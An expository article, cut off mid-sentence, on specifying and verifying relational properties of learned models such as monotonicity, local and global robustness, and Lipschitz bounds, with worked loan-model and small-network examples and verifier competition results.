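# Robustness, Monotonicity and Consistency of Learned Models as Relations Between Several Runs

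## Requirements that compare several runs of a model

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. People usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of inputs for which its output is right. But much of what they want from it concerns how its outputs for different inputs relate to each other. For example, two nearly identical photographs should get the same label, and a question should get the same reply after a rewording that keeps its meaning. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs from exact specifications, has a vocabulary for such requirements. Security researchers developed much of that vocabulary for ordinary software, and others have since applied it to learned models.

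*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two expectations that a bank might have of a credit-screening model. The first is that a person with no income should not get a loan. A single run refutes this if the model approves an applicant without income. The second is that a person who gets a loan should still get it if their income rises. Refuting this takes two runs, one in which the model approves an applicant and one in which it rejects the same applicant with a higher income.

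Suppose a toy model takes only yearly income, in thousands, and computes a score. The score is zero up to an income of 20, rises by one point per thousand to 30 points at an income of 50, and then falls by one point per thousand. The bank lends at 10 points or more. An applicant with no income scores 0 and gets a no, as the bank wants. An applicant with an income of 40 scores 20 and gets a yes, while one with 75 scores 5 and gets a no. Each decision looks unremarkable alone, since banks turn down people with good incomes for many reasons. Together, however, the yes at 40 and the no at 75 break the rule that a higher income must not turn a yes into a no.

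### Safety properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general definitions. It describes a system by the set of all its possible executions, and each execution by its trace, the sequence of states it passes through. For a learned model, the natural unit is a run, which is one evaluation of the model on one complete input, giving one output. "No income, no loan" is a requirement on individual runs. It divides all conceivable runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a model meets it when every run of the model is acceptable.

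It is also a safety property, meaning a requirement that a single run can refute. Clarkson and Schneider describe the violation as a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can undo. "Every request eventually gets a response" is not a safety property, because the response may still come after any finite wait. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots by specifying a set of undesired responses. Once a model has produced a harmful response, no further text makes that response harmless.

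A hyperproperty is any requirement on the set of a system's runs. The standard example, from security, is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with a high clearance not affect what users with a low clearance see. One run is not enough to detect a leak, because whether what a low-clearance user sees is acceptable depends on what they would have seen if the high-clearance users had done nothing.

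Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite number of runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all executions. However slow the executions observed so far, enough fast ones could still bring the mean below the limit. The same is true of a requirement of 95% accuracy over an endless stream of future applicants.

A hyperproperty is a k-safety property if every violation of it can be shown with at most k finite pieces of execution. The violating system can produce all of these pieces, and any system that can produce them all also violates the property. The 1-safety properties are the ordinary safety properties. The case k = 2 is older than the general one. Clarkson and Schneider trace it to Tachio Terauchi and Alexander Aiken, who in 2005 treated secure information flow as a safety problem and used the term 2-safety for requirements that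 two finite traces can refute.

The number k can be large. For example, the requirement that a model be right on at least 950 of a fixed list of 1,000 labelled applications is a 51-safety property, because 51 wrong answers are enough to violate it, but 50 are not. Other requirements, such as the mutual consistency of arbitrarily many yes-or-no answers, have no fixed k.

### The form for a deterministic model

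If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the definitions shrink to something much plainer. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that the input of a deterministic network fixes its whole execution, so that a statement about all executions is a statement about all inputs. Write f for the model. A k-safety property then takes this form:

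for all inputs x₁, …, xₖ: if P(x₁, …, xₖ), then Q(x₁, …, xₖ, f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)).

The input relation P picks out which inputs to compare, and the output relation Q is the condition that their outputs must meet. In the loan rule, k is 2. P holds when x₂ is the same record as x₁ with a higher income, and Q holds unless f(x₁) is a yes and f(x₂) is a no.

For deterministic models, formulas of this form express exactly the k-safety properties. If a formula fails for a model, the k inputs for which it fails, together with their outputs, show the failure, and no further run can undo it because the model always gives those outputs for those inputs. Conversely, for any k-safety property, certain sets of at most k input-output pairs are each enough to show that a deterministic model violates it. A model meets the property exactly when its own input-output pairs contain none of these sets. The property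 can therefore be written as a formula in which P always holds and Q holds exactly when the k pairs contain none of these sets. Clarkson and Schneider's original definition covers all systems, including nondeterministic ones, but they show that their main results also hold for restricted classes such as deterministic machines.

Q mentions the inputs as well as the outputs because in some requirements the permitted change in the output depends on how far apart the inputs are. One such requirement is that an extra thousand of income may move the score by at most one point. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, build this dependence into their definition for the same reason.

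In 2018 Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, sorted the desired properties of neural networks by whether a single run can refute them. They classed robustness over all inputs, monotonicity, and invariance under changes that keep an input's meaning as hyperproperties, and called all three "two-safety" properties. Their formula for monotonicity uses the loan example: if one applicant ranks above another on income, all else being equal, the first applicant's output must not rank below the second's. Seshia's 2021 talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, again uses a loan-rating network as the example of a hyperproperty. In 2022 Christakis and colleagues added NOMOS, a language for writing any k-safety property of a model as a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs, with a tool that searches for violations automatically.

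Their examples show that k counts runs of the model, not the inputs needed to state the requirement. In one example, a hotel review consists of a positive part and a negative part. The user appends the complaints in one review to those in another. The predicted sentiment of the lengthened review must not be more positive than that of the original. Three reviews appear in the specification, but the model runs on only two of them, so this is a 2-safety property.

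Refuting a requirement also takes fewer runs when its writer already knows one of the outputs. Suppose the bank has approved an applicant, Ana, and wants every applicant who matches her except for a higher income to be approved too. One run can refute this requirement, because Ana's result is already on file. This is why *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classifies local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input, as a safety property, and global robustness, which concerns all inputs, as a relational one.

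Most of the difficulty in writing such requirements is in the input relation, where a small omission can change the meaning completely. In Boetius and Leue's formal version of monotonicity, a chosen output should not increase when a chosen input feature increases. Their input relation admits every pair of inputs in which the second has at least as much of that feature as the first, but it does not require the other features to match. If the chosen feature is income, two applicants with the same income and different debts qualify as a pair in either order, so neither output may be higher than the other and the two must be equal. As written, the requirement therefore forces the output to depend on income alone. To avoid this, the input relation must also require all other features to be equal.

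### Putting copies of the model side by side

Tools for checking programs mostly handle requirements on one run. Self-composition lets them handle requirements on k runs by placing k copies of the model side by side and treating the combination as a single program. For the toy loan model, the combined program takes an income and a raise as one input and gives one verdict.

```
                 ┌─ income 40 ──► model, copy 1 ──► yes ─┐
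(40, raise 35) ──┤                                       ├──► yes, then no: violation
                 └─ income 75 ──► model, copy 2 ──► no ──┘
```

The requirement that the combined program never gives the verdict *violation* is an ordinary safety property, since one run of the combined program can refute it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that for every k-safety property of a system, there is a safety property of its k-fold composition that holds in exactly the same cases. In earlier work, the copies ran one after the other, with every variable in the second copy renamed so that the two could not interfere.

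The construction is especially easy for neural networks, because a network is a graph of simple arithmetic steps and one can duplicate the graph, as Athavale and colleagues do. Boetius and Leue add two small networks, which they design by hand instead of training. The one in front turns a single input into the k inputs to compare. The one at the end computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the outputs comply. The result is one network with one input and one output number, which existing checkers can in principle process. Boetius and Leue left an empirical test to future work.

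Seshia and colleagues remark that two-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify or test than ordinary ones. In practice they can be harder, because the combined network has k times as many units and a larger input space to cover. For example, the toy model takes one number as input, while its self-composition takes two.

Standard file formats have also been slow to support these requirements. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, reported that VNN-LIB, the usual language for stating what a checker should prove about a network, could not express hyperproperties without special tooling, partly because a VNN-LIB file could refer to only one network at a time. Boetius and Leue work around this limit by packing the copies into a single network. A successor, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), has since appeared. For systems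 built on language models, *Lumos* (2025) presents a specification language that can express relations between several responses.

When a check fails, the evidence is a counterexample, a concrete set of inputs that satisfies the input relation but whose outputs break the output relation. The incomes 40 and 75 form a counterexample to the loan rule. The incomes 40 and 25 also get a yes and a no, but they are not a counterexample, because the income fell. The incomes 55 and 65 satisfy the input relation, and the score drops from 25 to 15, but both applicants get a yes. That pair is a counterexample to the stricter requirement that the *score* never falls, but not to the requirement on decisions.

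A counterexample also does not show which output is wrong. The bank may decide that the applicant with 75 deserved a loan, or that the applicant with 40 did not. Changing either output removes the violation, but choosing which to change requires information that the relation does not contain.

### Models that ignore their input

A model that rejects every loan application satisfies "no income, no loan". It also satisfies "more income never turns a yes into a no", because it never outputs a yes. More generally, a model with one fixed output satisfies every requirement that certain inputs get the same answer, and every requirement that one output be no lower than another. It violates only relations that require outputs to differ, such as the requirement that a question and its negation get opposite answers.

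A model satisfies a requirement vacuously when it meets the requirement only because the condition never applies or because the model ignores the input in question. Such models are easy to build, and the problem can be hard to notice. Boetius and Leue formalise a fairness requirement under which changing only a person's sensitive attribute must not change the classification. In a footnote they call it overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the attribute from the network, which does not suffice for fairness in practice. Christakis and colleagues give the example that if a model classifies a blurred image of a digit correctly, it should also classify the sharp original correctly. A model that gets every blurred image wrong meets this requirement, however it classifies the sharp ones.

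A few labelled examples can rule out constant models, as long as they include both a yes and a no. Each example is a one-run requirement that a particular applicant get a particular answer. The relation "some two applicants get different answers" would also exclude constant models, but if the supply of possible applicants is unlimited, it is not a k-safety property for any k, because no finite number of identical answers refutes it. Relations therefore never replace accuracy requirements, since labelled examples are still needed. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a relation holds, either. If hardly any of the bank's past applicants earned more than 70, the toy model could do almost perfectly on the bank's test data and still break the rule about rising incomes.

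### What counts as the output when a model samples

The formula with P and Q assumes that each input x has a single output f(x). Language models usually compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draw one at random, so the same question can get different replies. To check whether the output stays the same, we first have to decide what counts as the output. Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and to a reworded version 69% of the time.

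If the output is the sampled text, independent draws for the original question and its rewording disagree in about 42.4% of cases (0.70 × 0.31 + 0.30 × 0.69). Two draws for the original question disagree in 42% of cases, so sampling alone accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. If "same question, same reply" must hold for every pair of possible runs, it rules out random variation, since every question counts as a rewording of itself. This resembles a security requirement that Clarkson and Schneider call observational determinism, under which a system must look deterministic to a low-clearance user.

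Alternatively, the output can be the text the model produces under a fixed random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed then becomes part of the input, and the model is deterministic again. If the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes when the number is below the probability of a yes, the two wordings get different answers only when the draw falls between 0.69 and 0.70, which happens 1% of the time. Christakis and colleagues fix seeds this way to test a program that lands a simulated spacecraft in an environment with random engine behaviour. Lowering the ground should make landing easier, so they play ten pairs of games, using the same seed for the original and the easier game in each pair, and require the program to win at least as many of the easier games as of the originals. They count each game as one run, which makes this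 a 20-safety property. Comparing totals is a weaker requirement than comparing each pair, because a seed on which the program wins only the harder game can be offset by one on which it wins only the easier game.

A fixed seed is less useful for long texts. Once two replies differ by a word, the same random numbers apply to different choices, so the shared seed guarantees little about the rest of the text.

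The remaining reading treats the whole probability distribution as the output. The two wordings then give 70/30 and 69/31, which violates a requirement that they be equal but satisfies a requirement that they agree within five percentage points. Clarkson and Schneider treat a requirement of this type, probabilistic noninterference. It requires that if two starting states look alike to a low-clearance user, everything that user might see has the same probability from both. They find that a finite set of executions can refute it if the system has finitely many states, because their executions include the probabilities. With a language model, someone who can read the probabilities needs only two runs to show a difference. Someone who sees only sampled replies can collect strong statistical evidence but never strictly refute the requirement, because any finite batch of replies could have come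 from two equal distributions that give every reply a nonzero probability.

The readings can disagree in either direction. A model that gives yes a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another has almost the same distribution for both, but its answer flips if a user sets it to always return the most likely one. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the general problem using a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but they do if the system is restricted to one of its permitted behaviours, always outputting the secret bit. So a result about a model's full range of replies may not hold when the model's randomness is switched off, and a measured rate of changed answers means little without the rate for the identical question asked twice.

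## Robustness around a single input

Local robustness is the most widely studied requirement on learned models. Interest in it goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that accurate image classifiers can change their answer after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Local robustness forbids such flips near one chosen input. Write x₀ for that input, class(x) for the class the model gives to an input x, and ε for a distance. The requirement is:

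for all inputs x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x₀).

The double bars stand for a distance. The most common choice, ℓ∞, is the largest change in any single number of the input. With ε = 8/255, each colour value in a picture may change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses ℓ0 to check robustness against changes to a few pixels. Researchers call the set of inputs within ε of x₀ an ε-ball, although under ℓ∞ it is a box.

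For models that output a number, the output must change by at most some small δ. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, distinguish this requirement from one for classifiers in which every input in the ball must get the true label of x₀. The classifier version also requires the model to classify x₀ correctly, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball fails it but satisfies the formula above.

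The formula compares two outputs, but it is an ordinary safety property, like the requirement about Ana's loan. Because x₀ and its class are constants, one further run can refute it. If the model labelled x₀ a stop sign, a single picture inside the ball that it labels a speed limit is enough to do so. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) treats local robustness as a case of the ordinary safety form, in which inputs from one region must give outputs in another. Retraining may change the class the model gives x₀, so the developer has to run x₀ again before repeating the check.

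### A check by hand

A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its output is the sum of the two units. At (0.5, 0.5) the units give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The network labels an input "high" when the output is above 0.75 and "low" otherwise. We want to know whether the label stays "high" when each input changes by up to 0.1, so that both range from 0.4 to 0.6.

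Interval bounds follow the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does the first unit.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second unit lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The output lies between 0.8 and 1.4.

Every output is at least 0.8, so the answer is "high" throughout the box. A few additions are therefore enough to prove local robustness, even though the box contains infinitely many inputs.

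The upper bound of 1.4 is too high. Reaching it would require x₂ = 0.6 for the first unit to equal 1.2 and x₂ = 0.4 for the second to equal 0.2. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it does not account for both units depending on the same x₂. The exact range is 0.8 to 1.2, because the output equals 2x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₁ + x₂ otherwise.

Interval bounds are sound, since they never certify a false property, but they are not complete. For example, they cannot prove that the output stays below 1.25, although it does. The looseness compounds in deep networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some intermediate bounds with interval bounds. The final bounds differed from those of a tighter method by up to 5.6 in a network of four layers with 256 units each, and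 by up to 792 in one with six layers.

### How complete verifiers refine the bounds

A first improvement is to keep each bound as a formula in the inputs instead of a single number. The first hidden unit equals x₁ + x₂, because that sum is always positive in the box. The second unit can be on or off, since its input a = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. On that range, max(0, a) is at most 0.5(a + 0.2), so the second unit is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Adding the two gives an output of at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which keeps part of the cancellation in x₂ and cannot exceed 1.3. This is the idea behind CROWN, the family of methods on which the leading verifiers build.

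The bound of 1.3 still doesn't show that the output stays below 1.25, so a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is on and the output is 2x₁, which is at most 1.2. If x₁ < x₂, the unit is off and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 1.2. This proves that the output stays below 1.25. If the property were instead that the output stays below 1.1, the search would end with a counterexample such as (0.6, 0.6), where the output is 1.2.

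A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₂ into n equal pieces and using plain interval bounds on each gives an upper bound of 1.2 + 0.2/n, so five pieces suffice for 1.25. Cutting x₁ alone does not help, because the piece that contains 0.6 still gives 1.4. Much of the engineering in verifiers therefore goes into choosing what to split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a split on a hidden unit may not tighten the bounds unless the method uses the resulting condition (here x₁ ≥ x₂) in its calculations. β-CROWN does this, and it can process thousands of cases in parallel on a GPU.

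Each undecided hidden unit can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so all known complete methods can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice they run with a time limit and report "unknown" if they reach it.

### What verifiers can handle

The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives the best picture of the current scale of verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,373 checks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built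 in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

The winner's results on six sets of checks show how little the size of a network says about difficulty:

| Checks | Parameters | Numbers per input | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
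| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 checks change only a single pixel. The vision transformers, which use the architecture behind language models, are about two thousand times smaller, and 77 of their 200 checks at ε = 1/255 remained open. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result is hard to assess because the designers of this set of checks removed inputs with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

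The share of settled checks also depends on which checks people submit. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds without any splitting, settled 1,551 of the 3,373. By contrast, the winner settled 38 of the 60 checks in one set, which were chosen to cover a range of difficulty and used networks trained to be provably robust. Training these networks for a larger ε lowered their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the correct classification was robust for 66.0% of test images. For ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

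A verifier can give wrong answers even when its method is sound. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. Rounding can also cause errors, since most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round after every step. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. Tools that check the actual code avoid this problem but perform much worse. On 912 pieces of neural-network code, with up to 170,000 parameters, eight such tools averaged 11% correct and 3% incorrect verdicts.

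Most bounding methods suit ℓ∞ boxes and handle ℓ2 balls badly, because the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a picture of 784 pixels, that is a factor of 28. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, track the rotated and stretched shape that a ball takes inside the network. On five small image networks, this raised the share of provably robust test images by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by more with branch and bound.

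Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights over two GPUs and cut peak memory by 34–39% for wide networks. Splitting the weights did not help during branch and bound, because most of the memory went to the slopes of the bounding lines, which the verifier tunes separately for each unit and case. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes.

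*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests of whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next piece of text after small changes to the numbers that represent its input. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, since they rely on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but random sampling and attacks showed that some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, they found no false certificates among the 450 cases tested on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

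### Which inputs the ball contains

All of these results concern chosen inputs. The hand-worked check covers 4% of the square in which both inputs run from 0 to 1. A box of the same width in each input, drawn around a picture of 784 pixels, covers about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸ of the possible pictures. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because nearly all the other pictures are visual noise that no camera would produce. Still, a new photograph will almost always lie outside every ball checked so far. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a model should behave well on the inputs it will actually meet, but nobody has a precise definition of that set, so specifications approximate it with small regions around known examples.

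A system could instead run the check on each new input as it arrives. This may take minutes per input, and a pass would show that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. Requiring robustness around every possible input would remove the dependence on chosen examples, but it has other problems, which the next section discusses.

The ball also serves as an approximation of the set of images that look the same to a person, and it can be too small. Brightening a whole picture by 10 steps out of 255 takes it outside the ball for ε = 8/255, although most people would see no difference. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full 255 steps.

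Text classifiers often read a sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers computed from it. Flinkow and colleagues note that while every point near an image is another image, the ball around a sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence. In that case, the model satisfies the robustness requirement vacuously, and a proof of robustness gives no guarantee about rewordings.

Several of the competition's benchmarks therefore use other regions. For the sentence classifiers in the table, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. This box contains the embeddings of real sentences but also points that correspond to no sentence, and some of the 662 counterexamples may be such points. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to produce slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier checks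 all the slants the second network can generate. The leading tools settled all 72 of these checks, but the proofs are relevant only to the extent that the generated slants are realistic.

### Models that are too stable

A ball can also be too large, so that it contains inputs whose right answer differs from that of x₀. Suppose that in the hand-worked example the right answer is "high" only when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.9. The point (0.42, 0.42) lies in the box and its right answer is "low", but the model outputs 0.84 and answers "high". The proof of robustness is still correct, but any model that is right at (0.5, 0.5) and robust there for ε = 0.1 must be wrong at (0.42, 0.42).

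Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Jens Behrmann and colleagues drew attention to this kind of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They built image classifiers that can run backwards, from internal numbers to a picture. They combined the numbers that determine the class of one image with all the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same output as the first. The changes were large, so this result was consistent with local robustness.

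In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues worked mainly with handwritten digits. They looked for changes that stayed within the ε for which a model was robust but led human labellers to read a different digit. They found such changes even for models with proofs of robustness, which kept their original answer, as the proofs guaranteed. Training against ordinary adversarial examples, in which a harmless change flips the model's answer, made models worse on examples where the digit itself had changed.

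If ε is too large, no model can be both correct and robust on every image. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5 under ℓ∞, the ball around every image contains the grey picture with all pixels at 0.5. A model that is correct and robust at both a 3 and an 8 would have to give that picture both labels. The conflict begins at a smaller ε, as soon as the ball around an image reaches a picture that people would label differently. The ε at which this happens varies from image to image, but benchmarks usually set one ε for a whole collection.

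Later work looked for ways to train against both failures. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans found the same trade-off in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. Training these models to ignore harmless word changes could make them ignore changes that altered the right answer, so Chen, Ji and Evans added examples of both kinds to the training. For images, Roland Rauter and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network can become fairly robust to both kinds of example if it trains on them at the same time rather than one after the other. They also found that the earlier algorithm for generating label-changing examples did not determine the new labels correctly, so they used labels from people instead.

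## Robustness at every input: why the obvious definition fails

Local robustness says nothing about inputs that nobody chose to check. The obvious remedy is to require the same stability around every input at once:

for all inputs x and y: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(y).

The simplest form of global robustness is a 2-safety property whose counterexamples are pairs of nearby inputs with different classes. It extends the local requirement to every input, but on most input spaces only models that give every input the same class can meet it.

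### Walking from one input to another

Suppose a model labels one picture "cat" and another of the same size "dog". Colour values run from 0 to 255, and ε allows each value to change by up to 8. We can turn the cat picture into the dog picture gradually, moving every colour value towards its target by at most 8 at a time. No value has to change by more than 255 in total, so 32 moves are enough.

Each picture in this sequence lies within ε of the one before it, so if the model met the requirement, they would all have the same class and the dog would be classified as "cat". Since the model classifies the dog as "dog", some pair of neighbouring pictures has different classes, and that pair is a counterexample. Binary search finds such a pair in five more runs. Each run classifies the middle picture, and the search continues in a half whose two ends have different classes.

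The same walk works in any box of inputs. The straight line from x to y can be divided into at least ‖x − y‖/ε equal steps, and a smaller ε only makes the walk longer. A walk also exists in a connected input space of any other shape. Take the set of all inputs reachable from x in steps of at most ε. Every input outside this set is more than ε away from everything in it, since otherwise one more step would reach it. A connected space cannot be split into two parts with a gap between them, so the set contains every input.

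The argument does not need the input space to be connected. Digital pictures are separate points, because colour values are whole numbers, but the walk from one picture to another still works when the gaps are no larger than ε. A classifier can meet the requirement and still use two classes only if some gap in the input space is wider than ε.

Categorical features create such gaps. Athavale and colleagues set the distance between two different values of a categorical feature, such as employment status, to 1. With a tolerance below 1, two people with different statuses are never neighbours, so the class may depend on status. But among people who share all their categorical features, the class cannot depend on income or any other continuous feature. Athavale and colleagues make this objection to two earlier fairness checkers that divide the input space in this way.

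Limiting the requirement to realistic pictures would not always make it harmless, and nobody has a precise definition of realistic pictures. Real photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart, but a handwritten 1 can turn into a 7 through digits that people might really write, so the walk never has to leave the realistic pictures.

### What a requirement of equal outputs enforces

The same argument works for any relation P between inputs, not only one based on distance. Suppose that f(x) = f(y) whenever P(x, y) holds. Take a chain of inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which P relates each input to the next, in either order. Then f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ), so x₀ and xₙ must have equal outputs even if P does not relate them directly.

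The requirement therefore holds for P exactly when it holds for the relation "some chain connects x and y". This larger relation is the transitive closure of P, with each pair counted in both directions. It is an equivalence relation, so it divides the inputs into groups, and a model meets the requirement exactly when it gives the same output for every input in a group.

Suppose a bank wants two applicants to get the same decision if their yearly incomes differ by at most 100 and their records otherwise match. Although this rule seems reasonable for any single pair, it prevents income from affecting the decision anywhere between zero and 100,000, because a thousand steps of 100 connect the two. The toy model from the beginning, which lends to people with incomes between 30,000 and 70,000, breaks the rule at 29,950 and 30,000. Any other income cut-off would break it too.

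If P is already an equivalence relation, the closure adds no pairs. Reordering a question's options gives such a relation, since two reorderings of one question are also reorderings of each other. Slight rewording that keeps the meaning is riskier, because many slight changes can add up to a different question.

The chain argument also works for any other transitive output relation, such as "not lower". This is not a problem for monotonicity, because its input relation, "the same record with a higher income", is already transitive. A usable definition of robustness must either replace equality with an output relation that is not transitive or leave some pairs of neighbours unconstrained.

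### Ties and abstentions

A classifier can be robust at every input without being constant if an input may have two classes. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a function of one number x with two scores that add up to 1. One score is larger when x is below −½, the other is larger when x is above ½, and in between they are equal. If a tied input belongs to both classes, any two inputs at most 1 apart share a class, so the function is globally robust for ε = 1. But this requires a strip of exact ties as wide as ε between the classes, and the paper calls such functions very artificial.

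Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the strip on purpose. They add an output ⊥, which means that the model declines to answer, and require:

for all inputs x and y: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(y), or class(x) = ⊥, or class(y) = ⊥.

The output ⊥, which means the model declines to answer, is compatible with both "cat" and "dog", but "cat" and "dog" are not compatible with each other. A path from an input labeled "cat" to one labeled "dog" is therefore allowed as long as it passes through inputs where the model outputs ⊥.

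To decide when to abstain, Leino and colleagues use a bound Kᵢ on how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance in the input. If class j has the highest score, moving the input by at most r can lower that score by at most Kⱼr and raise the score of a rival class i by at most Kᵢr. The model answers j only if its score exceeds the score of every rival i by more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r. Any answer other than ⊥ is then locally robust with radius r.

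A radius of r = ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. If two inputs at most ε apart both get an answer, the point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each and must have the same class as both, so the two answers agree. In effect, the system checks local robustness on each new input and gives no answer if the check fails. The check takes almost no extra time, because the bounds Kᵢ apply to all inputs and the developer computes them once, after training.

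A model can satisfy the definition by always answering ⊥. Leino and colleagues guard against this in training, where ⊥ never counts as the right label, and in testing, where they report the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a guarantee of robustness.

### Limits on how fast scores can change

Another approach drops classes altogether and limits the scores behind them:

for all inputs x and y: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ δ for every class i.

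*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* uses a definition of this (ε, δ) kind over a box of inputs. A model can satisfy it without being constant, because "differs by at most δ" is not transitive. Over n steps of size ε, a score can change by as much as nδ, so distant inputs can have very different scores.

The Lipschitz form makes the permitted change proportional to the distance:

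for all inputs x and y: |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every class i.

If a Lipschitz bound holds for all pairs of inputs within some ε of each other, however small, then it holds for all pairs, because the bounds on small steps along the straight line between two inputs add up. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* accordingly notes that its global Lipschitz property does not depend on ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, the ε-δ form allows a score to jump by 0.2 between two almost identical inputs, which the Lipschitz form rules out.

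Neither form guarantees that the class stays the same. If the scores of two classes change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each has moved by only 0.02, but the predicted class changes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object to score-based definitions for this reason. However, if no score can move by more than δ, the class cannot change where the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2δ.

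### Requiring stability only where the model is sure

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build their own definition on that lead. The margin of a class c at an input is its score minus the highest score of any other class. For a class c and a number m, they require:

for all inputs x and all permitted changes of x into x′: if the margin of c at x is at least m, then class(x′) = c.

The permitted changes can be small changes to every pixel, brightening, rotation or a blackened square. For each class, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest m that works, rather than choosing m in advance. They also define a variant for particular mistakes, since a developer may accept a changed picture of a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

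Athavale and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, use confidence instead of the margin. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For a threshold τ, the requirement is:

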